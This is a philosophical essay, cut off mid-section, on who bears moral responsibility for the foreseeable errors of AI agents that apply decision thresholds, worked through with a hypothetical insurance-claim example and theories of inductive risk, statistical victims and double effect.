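# Moral responsibility for the foreseeable errors of policies carried out by AI agents

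## What it means to choose an error rate for AI agents

Organisations now leave many decisions about individual people to AI agents, software systems that can pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. An agent might refuse an insurance claim, flag a patient for urgent care or select a military target. Someone must first decide how strong the evidence has to be for the agent to act, and usually knows from tests roughly how often the agent will be wrong. The moral problem is what this knowledge makes that person responsible for. An honest claimant who is refused a payout can say that the insurer's managers knew the agent would wrongly refuse some claims and used it anyway. The managers can reply that they chose a sound policy and never decided anything about that claimant.

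The problem is older than AI. A government that sets a speed limit expects some deaths under it but cannot say whose. With AI agents, the rule is often a number that a machine applies to every case. As Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, machine-learning systems are also harder to predict than ordinary software because they reach their outputs without a complete set of instructions. The person in charge can therefore know the error rate quite well but be almost unable to predict individual errors.

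### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

*Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) describes a two-step procedure that many classifiers, programs that sort cases into two groups, follow. The program first computes a score s(x) for case x, then compares it with a threshold τ. The system acts when s(x) ≥ τ and otherwise does not. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021), a study of liability for classifier errors, treats the choice of τ as the primary operational decision. The threshold-setter is the person or body that makes this choice. An agent built on a language model may have no explicit τ, only an instruction such as "refuse when the claim is clearly fraudulent". That instruction also determines when the agent acts, and tests can still measure the resulting error rate.

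A false positive is an action against someone who should have been left alone, here refusing an honest claim. A false negative is a failure to act when action was right, here paying a fraudulent claim. Suppose the score is an estimated probability of fraud and the insurer lowers its threshold for refusing claims from 0.8 to 0.6. Its agents will now also refuse claims that score between 0.6 and 0.8. Some of those claims are fraudulent and others are honest, so false negatives fall and false positives rise. Raising the threshold reverses both effects.

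No threshold removes both kinds of error unless every fraud scores higher than every honest claim. Evidence is seldom good enough for that, because an honest householder who has lost her receipts can look just like a fraudster who never had any. If both claims score 0.7, the agents refuse both at any threshold up to 0.7 and pay both at any higher one. The insurer can eliminate missed frauds by refusing every claim, or wrongful refusals by paying every claim. A better model narrows the overlap between the two groups' scores and can reduce both kinds of error at once, but the insurer must still choose how to trade off the errors that remain.

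An insurer can let its AI agents leave hard cases undecided. *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (2024) shows how a classifier can keep its error rate on the cases it decides below a chosen limit while leaving as few cases as possible undecided. Human adjusters must then decide the remaining cases. They will get some of them wrong too, and honest claimants will wait longer for their money.

In a hypothetical example of this trade-off, an insurer's AI agents decide 1,000,000 claims a year, of which 20,000 are fraudulent and 980,000 are honest. The insurer can choose threshold A or threshold B. A is lower, which makes it stricter with claimants.

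| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught, of 20,000 | 18,000 (90%) | 14,000 (70%) |
| Missed frauds (false negatives) | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Honest claims refused, of 980,000 (false positives) | 9,800 (1%) | 1,960 (0.2%) |
| Wrongful refusals as a share of all refusals | 35% | 12% |
| Errors of both kinds as a share of all claims | 1.2% | 0.8% |

An error rate means little without its denominator. At threshold A, the 9,800 honest claims refused are 1% of all honest claims and 35% of all refused claims. A manager could truthfully quote the first figure and a claimants' lawyer the second.

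Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, traces to this point a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores arrested people on their risk of rearrest. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that in one Florida county the program had wrongly marked 44.9% of the black defendants who were not rearrested as higher risk, against 23.5% of the white ones. The program's makers replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest whatever the defendant's race. Long explains that both statements could be true because the first gives a proportion of the people who were not rearrested and the second gives a proportion of the people with a given score. ProPublica's percentages also depended on its own threshold for high risk, set between scores of 4 and 5, which the program itself does not use.

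### How a small chance becomes a near-certainty

Tests let whoever sets the threshold predict the total number of errors. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* gives the standard result from learning theory that if future cases come from the same distribution as the test cases, the error rates in use will very probably be close to those in the test. This condition can fail, since fraudsters change their methods and a model can become outdated. While it holds, the person setting the threshold has good grounds for expecting a certain number of errors.

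An AI agent that is unlikely to make an error on any one claim may still be almost certain to make at least one over a year. Let e be the chance of an error on one claim, and suppose that errors on different claims are independent. The chance of getting n claims right is (1 − e)^n, so the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − e)^n. If e is 0.1%, that chance is 63% after 1,000 claims and passes 99% after about 4,600.

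At threshold B, each honest claimant has a 1 in 500 chance of being wrongly refused. The insurer handles nearly 2,700 honest claims a day, so it will almost certainly refuse at least one of them on the first day (the chance passes 99% after 2,301 claims). The yearly total is also predictable. If the errors are independent, the number of wrongful refusals will fall between about 1,870 and 2,050 in nineteen years out of twenty. Errors with a common cause arrive in clusters, which widens this range without changing the average. Nobody at the company could honestly claim in December to be surprised by the refusals, even though nobody could have named any of the claimants in January.

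### Why a threshold is a value judgment

The insurer can use statistics to predict what A and B will do. The classic argument that statistics cannot settle the choice between them comes from the philosophy of science. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so the scientist has to decide when it is strong enough. For Rudner, that depends on "how serious a mistake would be". We want to be more confident that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. A scientist who settles on a standard of evidence has therefore made an ethical judgment, knowingly or not.

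Rudner found the same judgment in the significance test. Someone who works at the 5% level is willing to be wrong in one of every twenty cases where there is nothing to find. The denominator matters here too, because the rate covers only those cases. Institutions also choose which errors to tolerate. The philosopher Heather Douglas, quoted in *Gatekeeping* (2026), observes that emergency rooms accept a very high rate of false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts accept that some guilty people will go free to avoid convicting the innocent.

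Decision theory gives a formula for setting the threshold according to how bad each kind of error is. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) give a false positive the weight c and a false negative the weight 1 − c, so that c expresses how bad the first is relative to the second. If a claim has probability p of being fraudulent, refusing it risks a false positive, with an expected harm of (1 − p)c, and paying it risks a false negative, with an expected harm of p(1 − c). Refusing does less expected harm when p(1 − c) > (1 − p)c, which simplifies to p > c, so the best threshold is c. An insurer that thinks a wrongful refusal is nine times as bad as a missed fraud should set its threshold at 0.9, and one that thinks they are equally bad should set it at 0.5. This holds if the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that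 about 70% of claims with a score of 0.7 are fraudulent.

We can also infer values from the choice of error rate. Compared with B, A catches 4,000 more frauds but refuses 7,840 more honest claims. Anyone who prefers A because it does less harm overall must therefore think a missed fraud is at least 1.96 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Managers who choose A act as if they had accepted such a ratio, even if they never discussed it.

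Leaving the threshold at a default setting does not avoid the judgment. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) finds a threshold of one half well motivated if the two errors do equal harm and the prediction model is correctly specified. Judging a system by its accuracy, the share of all cases it gets right, also treats the two errors as equally harmful. In a survey of 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, Flores and colleagues found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, points out that accuracy misleads badly when the cases that matter are rare. The insurer could pay every claim, stop no fraud and still be right 98% of the time. Threshold A is 98.8% accurate and B is 99.2% accurate, so a manager who went by accuracy would pick B without examining whether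 a missed fraud does as much harm as an honest person's lost payout.

The best threshold also depends on whose costs go into c. *Algorithmic Insurance* shows that a firm's best threshold varies with its exposure to liability and its appetite for risk. A claimant who cannot afford to mend her roof would choose a different one. On Long's account, a fair procedure sets its thresholds by giving appropriate weight to the interests of everyone it exposes to the risk of a wrong decision. By that standard, an insurer that applied the formula correctly but counted only its own costs would still treat claimants unfairly.

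The best-known objection to Rudner came from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in 1956. Jeffrey argued that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and leave the decisions to the people who act on those probabilities. In his example, as Karaca retells it, a doctor is deciding whether to give a polio vaccine to a child, and a veterinarian is deciding whether to give the same vaccine to a monkey. Both need to know how probable it is that the vaccine contains no active virus, but a mistake would have very different consequences in each case, so a single verdict of "safe" cannot suit both decisions. Rudner had already replied to a version of this objection by arguing that to report a probability of p is to accept a hypothesis, namely that the probability is p. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), grants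 that critics were right about Rudner's argument but gives a different argument for his conclusion as it applies to scientists who advise on policy.

Most of this dispute need not be settled for AI agents, because Jeffrey moved the value judgment from the scientist to whoever acts on the probability, and that person is the threshold-setter. It is less clear whether the engineers who built the model share in the judgment. Karaca argues that they do, because the errors to be avoided in training usually differ in seriousness, and the engineers have to specify by how much. Their answer shapes the model before any insurer sets a threshold. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, considers some such arguments too quick but agrees that putting learning algorithms into practice inevitably involves value judgments. Rudner's argument establishes only that the threshold-setter makes an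 ethical choice. It doesn't establish whether the choice is a good one or what the threshold-setter owes to the people it harms.

### Four senses of "responsible"

Silk (2021) writes in *Who Is Accountable for Inductive Risk in AI?* that the person who creates a model is responsible for making the moral judgments about its errors. "Responsible" here means that making those judgments is the person's task. A claimant who calls the insurer responsible for her loss means something else, and may mean several things at once. Vincent (2010) distinguishes six concepts of responsibility in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* and uses them to explain several common sources of dispute. Four senses matter most for harm that has already happened.

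A person may simply have *caused* the harm. Porter and colleagues ask only whether something was *a* cause, using a test from legal theory. Something passes the test if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to bring about the result. The agents refuse a claim because its score reached the threshold, so the choice of threshold passes, as do the model's training data and the claimant's missing receipts. Because so many things count as causes in this sense, causing a harm does little by itself to settle who is morally responsible for it.

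Being *answerable* means owing the people affected an explanation and a response, whether or not one deserves blame. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The parents may still demand that the driver account for what happened, and he would disrespect them if he shrugged it off as bad luck.

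To be *blameworthy* is to deserve blame for having acted wrongly without excuse. Porter and colleagues hold that blame is fair only if the person caused the harm, could have chosen not to, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another. The insurer's managers seem to meet the first three conditions for the wrongful refusals taken as a group. It is debatable whether they fell short of a duty, and whether foreseeing the total number of wrongful refusals amounts to foreseeing each one.

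Finally, a person or company may *owe repair*, which could mean paying the claim with interest, compensating for the delay, or apologising. They can owe this without being blameworthy. Under strict liability, as Kiener notes, a defendant can be liable despite having taken every precaution, and an employer can be liable for an employee's wrong. The insurer might owe money to all 9,800 claimants refused at threshold A even if nobody who works there did anything blameworthy.

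These distinctions are relevant to the fear of a responsibility gap, where a machine causes harm for which no person can properly bear responsibility. Kiener reports that the usual reasoning behind this fear is that nobody had enough control or foresight. Someone who sets a threshold can largely foresee and control the error rate, but can do little to foresee or control any particular refusal.

### The policy, the error and the victim

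People can be responsible for different things as well as in different senses. Porter and colleagues distinguish the decisions of people and institutions from the outputs of an AI system, and both from the consequences. When the managers adopt threshold A, they make a policy-level choice that sets the rule for a million claims without examining any of them. An agent's refusal of one householder's claim is a case-level decision, and her leaking roof is a consequence. Someone might blame the managers for choosing A when B was better, yet deny that they are to blame 9,800 times over. One could also think A was the best policy available and still insist that each honest claimant who lost out under it has a complaint of her own.

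The managers' responsibility for the harm depends heavily on whether they intend it or merely foresee it. Harm is *intended* when it is a person's aim or the means to that aim. It is *merely foreseen* when the person expects it but neither seeks it nor needs it for the plan to work. Two insurers could use the same threshold for refusing claims and still differ in this respect. An insurer that wants to stop fraud merely foresees the wrongful refusals, since it would be glad if its agents never refused an honest claim. An insurer that lowers its threshold because turning down honest people saves money intends them.

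Victims can also be statistical or identified. A *statistical victim* is someone who will be harmed but whom nobody can name when the choice is made, while an *identified victim* is already known. When the managers set the threshold, all the honest claimants it will harm are statistical victims. If a manager later opened one file, saw that the claim was honest and let the refusal stand, that claimant would be an identified victim. Lawyers similarly distinguish knowing that an activity will very probably harm someone (statistical knowledge) from knowing that a particular act will very probably harm a particular person (individualized knowledge).

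The same claimant's position can also be judged *ex ante*, by the chances she faced before the outcome was known, or *ex post*, by what she ended up suffering. *Ex ante*, threshold B exposed her to a 1 in 500 risk and gave her some protection against the cost of fraud, but she ended up losing the whole payout.

Six answers compete, though some of them can be held together:

- The threshold-setter is responsible for every error, having known that the errors would come and chosen the rule that produces them.
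- Errors that the threshold-setter foresaw but did not intend are easier to justify than intended harm, provided that there was a good enough reason to accept them.
- Someone who takes a careful and justified risk does not become more blameworthy by taking it a million times, even though harm is then almost certain.
- A policy that was fair to each person, given the chances they faced beforehand, wrongs none of the people who later lose out under it.
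- Some errors under a justified policy are nobody's fault, because even a system as reliable as anyone could fairly demand will make a few.
- Somebody owes every victim an explanation and a response, whether or not anybody deserves blame.

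## The view that the threshold-setter is responsible for every error

An honest claimant whom an AI agent turns down may never learn who chose the threshold. On the most demanding of the six answers, the people who chose it are responsible for her loss just as if they had refused her claim themselves, and the same goes for everyone else whom the agents wrongly refuse. For the insurer that adopts threshold A, the strongest argument for this view runs as follows:

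1. The managers are practically certain that their agents will refuse honest claims, about 9,800 of them a year.
2. The managers could choose a policy that would harm fewer honest people.
3. Nobody else decides the refusals. AI agents carry them out, and the agents are not themselves responsible for what they do.
4. People who freely bring about a harm that they expect are responsible for it, whether or not they want it to happen.
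5. The harm falls on real people, even though nobody can name them when the managers choose.
6. Therefore each of the 9,800 refusals is the managers' doing, and they are responsible for it.

The first three steps are mostly matters of fact. The managers can forecast the yearly total closely, so they can hardly deny that they expected the refusals.

The claim that the managers could have chosen otherwise is easier to make about some refusals than about others. A and B are two cut-offs on the same scale of scores, so A refuses all 1,960 honest claimants whom B would refuse and another 7,840 whom B would pay. The managers could have spared those 7,840 by choosing B. To spare the other 1,960, they would have had to raise the threshold above B, hire people to check every refusal, or stop refusing claims. All of these were possible but would have cost more.

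The managers still seem responsible for a refusal when the agent only compares a score with the threshold they set, although some philosophers think they would not be if the machine were sufficiently autonomous.

Steps 4 and 5 are the argument's main philosophical claims. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick gave the classic defence of step 4, and the American legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling has defended step 5.

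### Why a foreseen harm counts as chosen

Sidgwick argued in *Methods of Ethics* (1907) that, in exact moral or legal discussion, a person's intention should include every consequence the person foresees as certain or probable. On this usage, the managers intend to refuse some honest claimants, though most people would say that they intend to stop fraud and merely expect those refusals. Sidgwick's reason was that we cannot escape responsibility for foreseen bad consequences "by the plea that we felt no desire for them", since we choose them along with the results we want.

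Sidgwick treated what a person wants as part of the motive, which he judged separately from the intention. A man who commits perjury to save a parent's life has a good motive and a wrongful intention. The insurer's managers may also have an excellent motive, since fraud raises everyone's premiums. But they choose a policy under which their agents catch 18,000 frauds and turn away 9,800 honest people in a year. In the narrower sense of "intend", the managers do not intend the refusals. Sidgwick's reason still applies to them because it depends on what they chose, whether or not we call the refusals intended.

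The idea is older than Sidgwick. Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* (1990), finds it in Jeremy Bentham, who called expected side effects "obliquely" intentional and saw no crucial moral difference between them and the effects a person aims at. Non-utilitarians have held it too. Schoeman, in *Intention, Foreseeability, and Responsibility*, quotes Thomas Aquinas, who thought a person shows a worse will by going ahead with an act after seeing that much harm may follow from it.

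Duff discusses the legal case of Barrett, who tried to free some fellow Fenians, members of an Irish revolutionary movement, by exploding a bomb against the wall of their prison. The explosion killed twelve people who lived nearby, and a court convicted him of murder on the grounds that he must have known the bomb was likely to kill. His plan did not depend on anyone dying. Duff nonetheless thinks that if Barrett was certain people would die, we would surely hold him fully responsible for the deaths, and it is hard to see why it would matter whether he could have named the victims.

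Sidgwick's rule leaves a gap when we apply it to a threshold. It covers consequences that a person foresees as certain or probable. The managers are certain that there will be thousands of wrongful refusals, but each honest claimant has only a 1 in 100 chance of being wrongly refused. Read strictly, the rule makes the managers responsible for the total but not for any particular refusal. One reply is that the total consists only of particular refusals, so managers who were responsible for none of them would not be responsible for anything. Heinzerling's work supplies a fuller reply.

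### Whether statistical victims are real people

American agencies that regulate pollution, roads and consumer products often weigh the cost of a safety rule against the deaths it would prevent, so they put a price on what economists call a statistical life. When Heinzerling (2000) attacked the practice in *The Rights of Statistical People*, the price was $5.8 million at the Environmental Protection Agency and $2.5 million at the Department of Transportation. Regulators still use such a figure, as Waisman (2026) describes in *At Risk with No Benefit*. Analysts told Heinzerling and her contemporaries that the figures applied only to people whom nobody could name. She found this distinction puzzling. We do not let a man shoot someone because the death is worth $10 million to him and the price of a life is lower, so why should a polluter be able to rely on the same calculation?

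According to Heinzerling, "a statistical life" might mean a life that someone will probably lose, although we do not know whose and the estimate is uncertain. She denies that either feature justifies weaker protection. When someone put cyanide in Tylenol painkiller capsules in 1982, nobody knew who would swallow the next one, but this did not weaken the response. City dwellers, by contrast, regularly walk past homeless people who are standing in front of them asking for help. Heinzerling suspects that we help the people we identify with, whether or not we know who they are. Uncertain science is a reason for regulators to adjust their estimate of how many people will die, but not to value those people less.

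A statistical life might instead be only a sum of small risks. Suppose 1,000 people each face a 1 in 1,000 risk of death and would each pay $5 to remove it. Analysts would value the "life" at $5,000, but on this interpretation that is the price of a thousand small risks. Heinzerling replies that analysts do not keep to this interpretation. They discount the value from the likely date of death, not from the date of exposure to the risk, and they divide it into years of life. Both practices make sense only if the analysts are pricing a life. She also regards risk and death as separate injuries, so a price for the risk leaves out the death.

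Heinzerling argues that a regulator who permits deaths because preventing them would cost too much in effect allows one person to kill another whenever the alternative is expensive. She accepts that courts may put a sum on a death afterwards, since refusing all compensation would be perverse, but holds that setting a price in advance denies the victim's right not to be harmed. She also objects to valuations that assign less value to the lives of old, sick or disabled people. In *Knowing Killing and Environmental Law* (2006), she later identified the value at stake as a moral commitment against knowing killing, which she considered incompatible with cost-benefit analysis.

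Other lawyers have applied this argument to criminal law. Moffa (2018), in *Environmens Rea*, considers whether policymakers could be criminally culpable for environmental decisions, and holds that it does not matter if the dead are unidentified. Arkush and Braman (2024) conclude that American prosecutors could charge fossil fuel companies with every type of homicide short of first-degree murder, which they do not assess.

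In some ways the insurer's claimants fit Heinzerling's argument better than the victims of pollution do. An estimate of cancer deaths may rest on tests on rats, whereas the insurer has measured its error rate on claims like those it will decide. A regulator allows other people to do harm, while the insurer's own agents refuse the claims. The Tylenol case also shows that a small risk to each person, such as the 1 in 100 chance, is not enough by itself to remove responsibility for what happens to any of them. Each person who bought the capsules ran a very small risk, yet nobody doubts that the poisoner was responsible for each death. A defender of the managers can still reply that the cases differ because the poisoner presumably wanted people to die.

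Heinzerling's objection to prices is harder to apply to an insurer, because she defends a right against physical harm, above all against being killed. An insurer that weighs wrongful refusals against missed frauds also sets a kind of price in advance, and it could not choose a threshold sensibly without one. A lost payout is serious, but people accept prices for financial losses that they would not accept for deaths. A narrower part of her argument does apply to the 9,800 refusals, which is that the managers cannot treat a loss as less real just because it did not yet belong to anyone in particular in January.

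### Whether the argument proves too much

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe fiercely criticized Sidgwick. *The Ethical Relevance of the Intended/Foreseen Distinction According to Anscombe* (Cavanaugh, 2015) sets out her reasons. One is that anyone who builds roads and fast vehicles, or sends ships to sea, can predict that people will die. An argument that makes the managers responsible for each refusal seems to make every railway operator and every legislator who votes for a speed limit a killer.

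Morawski (2009), in *Lisa Heinzerling*, a hostile political column, makes a similar objection using the example of an ordinary motorist, who knows on leaving home that a child might run in front of the car. This version is weak because one careful driver will almost certainly kill nobody, and the argument applies only to people who are practically certain that harm will follow. A national railway or a legislature does meet that condition, so the objection has to use them as its examples. Heinzerling appears willing to accept the consequence. Morawski quotes her as saying that her view "makes killers" of the people who produce electricity, oil and chemicals. The legal scholar Kenneth Simons rejects it, arguing that a careful risk does not become more culpable when someone takes it many times.

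Cavanaugh, following Anscombe, instead draws the line at knowing that a particular act will kill. An airline knows with statistical certainty that some of its flights will eventually crash, but it does not murder the passengers who die. If it sent up a particular plane knowing that the plane would crash, it would be guilty of murder even if it did not want anyone dead. By that test, managers who set a threshold resemble the airline in its normal business, while a manager who reads an honest claimant's file and lets the refusal stand resembles the airline that sends up the doomed plane. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, she thought that an act statistically certain to kill innocent people could still be murder, depending on the details.

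People in charge usually cannot avoid responsibility by allowing no harm at all, either. Michaelson, in *Rethinking Regulatory Reform* (1996), describes American attempts to rule out all harm. The Delaney Clause banned cancer-causing food additives in any amount, and as laboratories learned to detect smaller traces, it threatened to make ordinary fruit and vegetables illegal. In a 1980 case about benzene, a chemical that causes cancer, the Supreme Court rejected a demand for risk-free workplaces. According to the leading opinion, people drive cars and breathe city air without regarding either as unsafe. Michaelson accepts that some risk is unavoidable but insists that regulators should recognise that when they set the level, they are deciding how many people will die.

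The argument also seems to make the threshold-setter responsible for harms they fail to prevent. Anscombe also worried about this, and Cavanaugh illustrates her worry with a case from Bernard Williams. A traveller called Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty prisoners, and the captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one. If Jim is as responsible for the results of refusing as for what he does, then by refusing to commit one murder he seems to commit nineteen. Anscombe thought this absurd, because Jim neither aims at those deaths nor uses them as a means, and his only alternative is murder.

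The managers are in a similar position with false negatives. At threshold A their agents miss 2,000 frauds, and honest policyholders pay for these through their premiums. If the managers are responsible for every error of both kinds, they are responsible for 11,800 errors under A and 7,960 under B, and no threshold brings the number to zero.

The insurer has a partial answer. The argument for holding the managers responsible relied on there being no other responsible person between their choice and the harm. That is true when a valid claim is refused, but when a fraud is missed, the fraudster is also responsible. A hospital cannot give this answer. When its agents fail to flag a patient who is having a heart attack, no wrongdoer shares the responsibility, so whoever set the threshold must answer for missed emergencies as well as false alarms.

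### How someone can be responsible for a justified harm

Supporters of the argument can accept all these cases and deny that they are absurd. They can say that a person may be responsible for a harm that it was right to cause. Duff distinguishes responsibility from blame. Holding people responsible for an effect means saying that they must justify or excuse it to avoid blame. For example, someone who kills an attacker in self-defence kills intentionally and is responsible for the death, but may have a complete justification.

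Duff holds people responsible for an expected side effect only when it counts as a reason against what they did. If I cross a snow-covered lawn, I know I will leave marks, but normally I have nothing to justify because there was no reason to keep the snow unmarked. An honest person's lost payout does count against refusing her claim. In Duff's terms, the managers intend to adopt threshold A *despite* the 9,800 refusals. They do not intend the refusals, but they bring them about intentionally.

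On this account, the railway operator is responsible for the deaths on its lines but can often justify running the trains. It is then much less alarming that the managers are responsible whichever threshold they choose, since this means only that they must justify their choice. They have to show why catching 4,000 more frauds was worth refusing 7,840 more honest people, and why they did not pay for the checks that might have spared the other 1,960. They cannot say that they never decided anything about the claimant with the leaking roof, because they decided that people in her position would lose their payouts.

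This reply saves the argument by weakening its conclusion. A claimant who is told that the managers are responsible for her loss will probably think they wronged her. On Duff's account, it means that they need a justification, which they may have. The dispute is then about what counts as a justification. Heinzerling denies that the cost of preventing a death can justify failing to prevent it, but an insurer will say that the cost of preventing a wrongful refusal sometimes can justify allowing one.

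The difference between responsibility and wrongdoing also matters for the contrast between intended and foreseen harm. Many consequentialists, who judge acts by their consequences, argue roughly as Sidgwick did that people are as responsible for the harm they foresee as for the harm they intend, so the contrast cannot affect whether an act is right. Oakley and Cocking reject this inference in *Consequentialism, Moral Responsibility, and the Intention/Foresight Distinction* (1994). They cite Helga Kuhse, who holds that what matters is that a person freely chose an outcome that included the harm over one that did not. They reply that even if Kuhse is right about responsibility, it does not follow that intended and foreseen harm are morally equivalent. A contract killer and a woman who kills in self-defence are both fully responsible for a death, but nobody concludes that their acts were equally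 permissible.

Some consequentialists concede that the contrast matters for judging a person's character, but not for judging the act. Oakley and Cocking argue that a consequentialist cannot consistently concede this, and that even if one could, the concession would separate our judgments of people from our judgments of what they do. They do not rely on the doctrine of double effect, which says that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause it as a means. They think the doctrine is an inadequate attempt to express a real difference.

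If responsibility and permissibility are separate, part of Anscombe's case against Sidgwick is weaker than it looks. She feared that if we were equally responsible for everything we foresee, absolute prohibitions would break down and we could only weigh one evil against another. But Jim could accept some responsibility for the nineteen deaths he might have prevented and still hold that he was forbidden to shoot anyone.

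The same reasoning applies to two insurers that both adopt threshold A, one to stop fraud and the other because it profits from turning honest people away. The managers of each may be fully responsible for 9,800 wrongful refusals, but it could still be permissible for the first insurer to use the threshold and wrong for the second. Oakley and Cocking's objection is compatible with that verdict but does not establish it. That would require explaining why harm is worse when a person aims at it or uses it as a means than when they accept it as a side effect, and the explanation may not apply to every threshold-setter. David Enoch has argued that the distinction does not apply to the state, and Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule have made a related argument about a government's acts and omissions.

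## The view that errors are foreseen but not intended

The insurer's managers can admit that they expected 9,800 wrongful refusals at threshold A and still insist that they were not trying to refuse a single honest claim. This defence relies on the doctrine of double effect, which Catholic moral theologians developed for acts that have both a good effect and a bad one. In its usual form, the doctrine permits such an act only on four conditions:

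1. The act is not wrong in itself, leaving aside the bad effect.
2. The person does not want the bad effect for its own sake.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify accepting the bad one.

Philosophers usually illustrate the doctrine with two bomber pilots. One destroys a weapons factory and expects the blast to kill a hundred people who live nearby. The other kills a hundred civilians to frighten their government into surrendering. Many people think the raid on the factory could be permissible and the raid on the civilians could not, although the death toll is the same. The political philosopher Michael Walzer thought the four conditions were too weak. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he added that soldiers must also try to reduce the danger to civilians, even if this means accepting some risk or harm themselves.

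The insurer's act is adopting threshold A. Refusing fraudulent claims is not wrong in itself. The managers do not want honest people to lose their payouts, and turning away an honest person stops no fraud, so it does not seem to be a means to their goal. The fourth condition still requires them to justify choosing A over B, so the fact that they did not intend the wrongful refusals is not a complete defence. If Walzer's addition applies to them, they must also show that they spent a reasonable amount on preventing those refusals.

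### Whether the plan would still work without the harm

A common way to find out what people intend is to imagine that the harm doesn't happen and ask whether their plan would still succeed. The pilot would still have destroyed the weapons factory if everyone living nearby had survived, but the other raid would have failed if the civilians had survived, because it would have frightened nobody. Now suppose that every honest claimant's score had fallen below threshold A, so that the agents refused only the 18,000 frauds. An insurer that wanted to stop fraud would still have achieved its aim, and would have had fewer angry customers.

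It is harder to say that the errors are unintended if the goal is to save money. Suppose that every claim is for $5,000. By moving from B to A, the insurer keeps $20 million that would have gone to fraudsters and $39.2 million that it owed to honest customers. If the stricter system costs an extra $25 million a year, it pays for itself only because of the wrongful refusals. Managers who knew this and adopted A to raise profits would be relying on the harm, even if they disliked it. They could remove this suspicion by choosing a threshold that would still be worthwhile if the insurer later paid every honest claimant it had refused.

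Even if we can establish what the managers intended, their intentions may not determine whether they were allowed to adopt A. Judith Jarvis Thomson objected that people deciding whether an act is permissible should look at the act and its effects, not at their own motives. On her view, threshold A cannot be permissible for an honest insurer and forbidden to a greedy one if it affects the same people in the same way. Enoch (2007), in *Intending, Foreseeing, and the State*, describes a reply by William Fitzpatrick, who thinks the doctrine is about the intentions with which someone *could* perform the act. Since an insurer could adopt A simply to stop fraud, the greedy insurer might be doing something permissible for a bad reason. Enoch answers that Fitzpatrick must then explain why some acts can be done with an innocent intention and others cannot. He thinks the explanation would have to come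 from how the harm is connected to the goal, which would make the intention itself irrelevant to whether the act is permissible.

It is also unclear why being a means should make a harm worse. Enoch observes that the distinction appeals to people mostly because of their reactions to particular cases, not because of arguments. Warren Quinn tries to explain those reactions by asking, in Enoch's summary, whether the victim's involvement contributes to the agent's purpose. The deaths of civilians in a terror bombing serve the pilot's purpose. An honest claimant contributes nothing to the fight against fraud, so on Quinn's account the insurer does not use her.

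### Why a wrongful refusal is not like pollution

In the usual cases of double effect, the people harmed are not part of anyone's plan, as when smoke from a steel factory gives the neighbours asthma. An honest claimant whose claim the agents refuse is in a different position, because the insurer stops fraud by refusing claims like hers. The managers intend such refusals, and the only thing they do not intend is that some of them will be wrong.

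The doctrine of double effect does not fit her case well if the act is the refusal of her claim. The factory raid destroys weapons and kills neighbours, so we can weigh its two effects against each other. Refusing her claim has no good effect to weigh, since she was not committing fraud, though at most it shows other people that the insurer is strict. The benefits come from other refusals. The managers can therefore use double effect to defend the policy as a whole, but not the refusal of her claim on its own.

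A critic can press the point by looking only at the claims that A refuses and B would pay. Of these 11,840 claims, 7,840, or about two in three, are honest. The insurer cannot tell the honest claims from the other 4,000, so it catches those 4,000 by refusing all 11,840. It seems artificial to call refusing the whole group the means and refusing its honest majority a side effect.

Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of closeness. In a well-known example, a large man gets stuck in the mouth of a cave and his companions blow him up to get out. They could say they intended only to clear the opening and merely foresaw his death, but hardly anyone would accept this. If we can always describe the intended part of an act so narrowly that it leaves out the harm, the doctrine forbids almost nothing.

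The managers have a better answer than the cavers, because no one could realistically blow up a man without killing him, whereas refusing a claim is harmful only if the claim is valid. A better model could separate the valid claims from the invalid ones, and the managers would then happily pay the 7,840. A health officer who quarantines a hundred travellers, knowing that about five of them carry a disease, is in a similar position. She deliberately confines all hundred, including the healthy ones. It would be odd to say that she intends to confine healthy people *as* healthy people, but just as odd to tell a healthy traveller that his confinement was an unintended side effect. She owes him a reason why it was fair to confine him when she could not tell whether he was ill.

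People who harm the wrong person usually plead mistake instead of double effect. A householder who injures a visitor, honestly and reasonably taking him for a burglar, meant to injure him but was wrong about who he was. A human adjuster who refuses an honest claim in good faith can say something similar. The managers cannot say they were mistaken about the total number of errors, because they predicted it. Nor can they say they thought each refusal was probably right, because although 88% of refusals at threshold B are correct, most of the extra refusals under A are not.

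Double effect can therefore cover harm to the wrong person as well as harm to bystanders, provided that we are judging the policy. The two harms still differ morally, because a claimant whom the agents wrongly refuse for suspected fraud is treated as a cheat as well as losing her money, whereas a neighbour who breathes the factory's smoke is injured but not accused of anything.

### The reports about Lavender

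+972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), a report by Yuval Abraham on the Israeli army's targeting in Gaza, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. It described a system of that name which, according to the magazine's sources, marked people as suspected militants. The report put the system's errors at about 10% of cases and said that officers often acted as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on a target. Common Dreams repeated the report's claim that the army knew in advance that 10% of the targets did not belong to Hamas's military wing.

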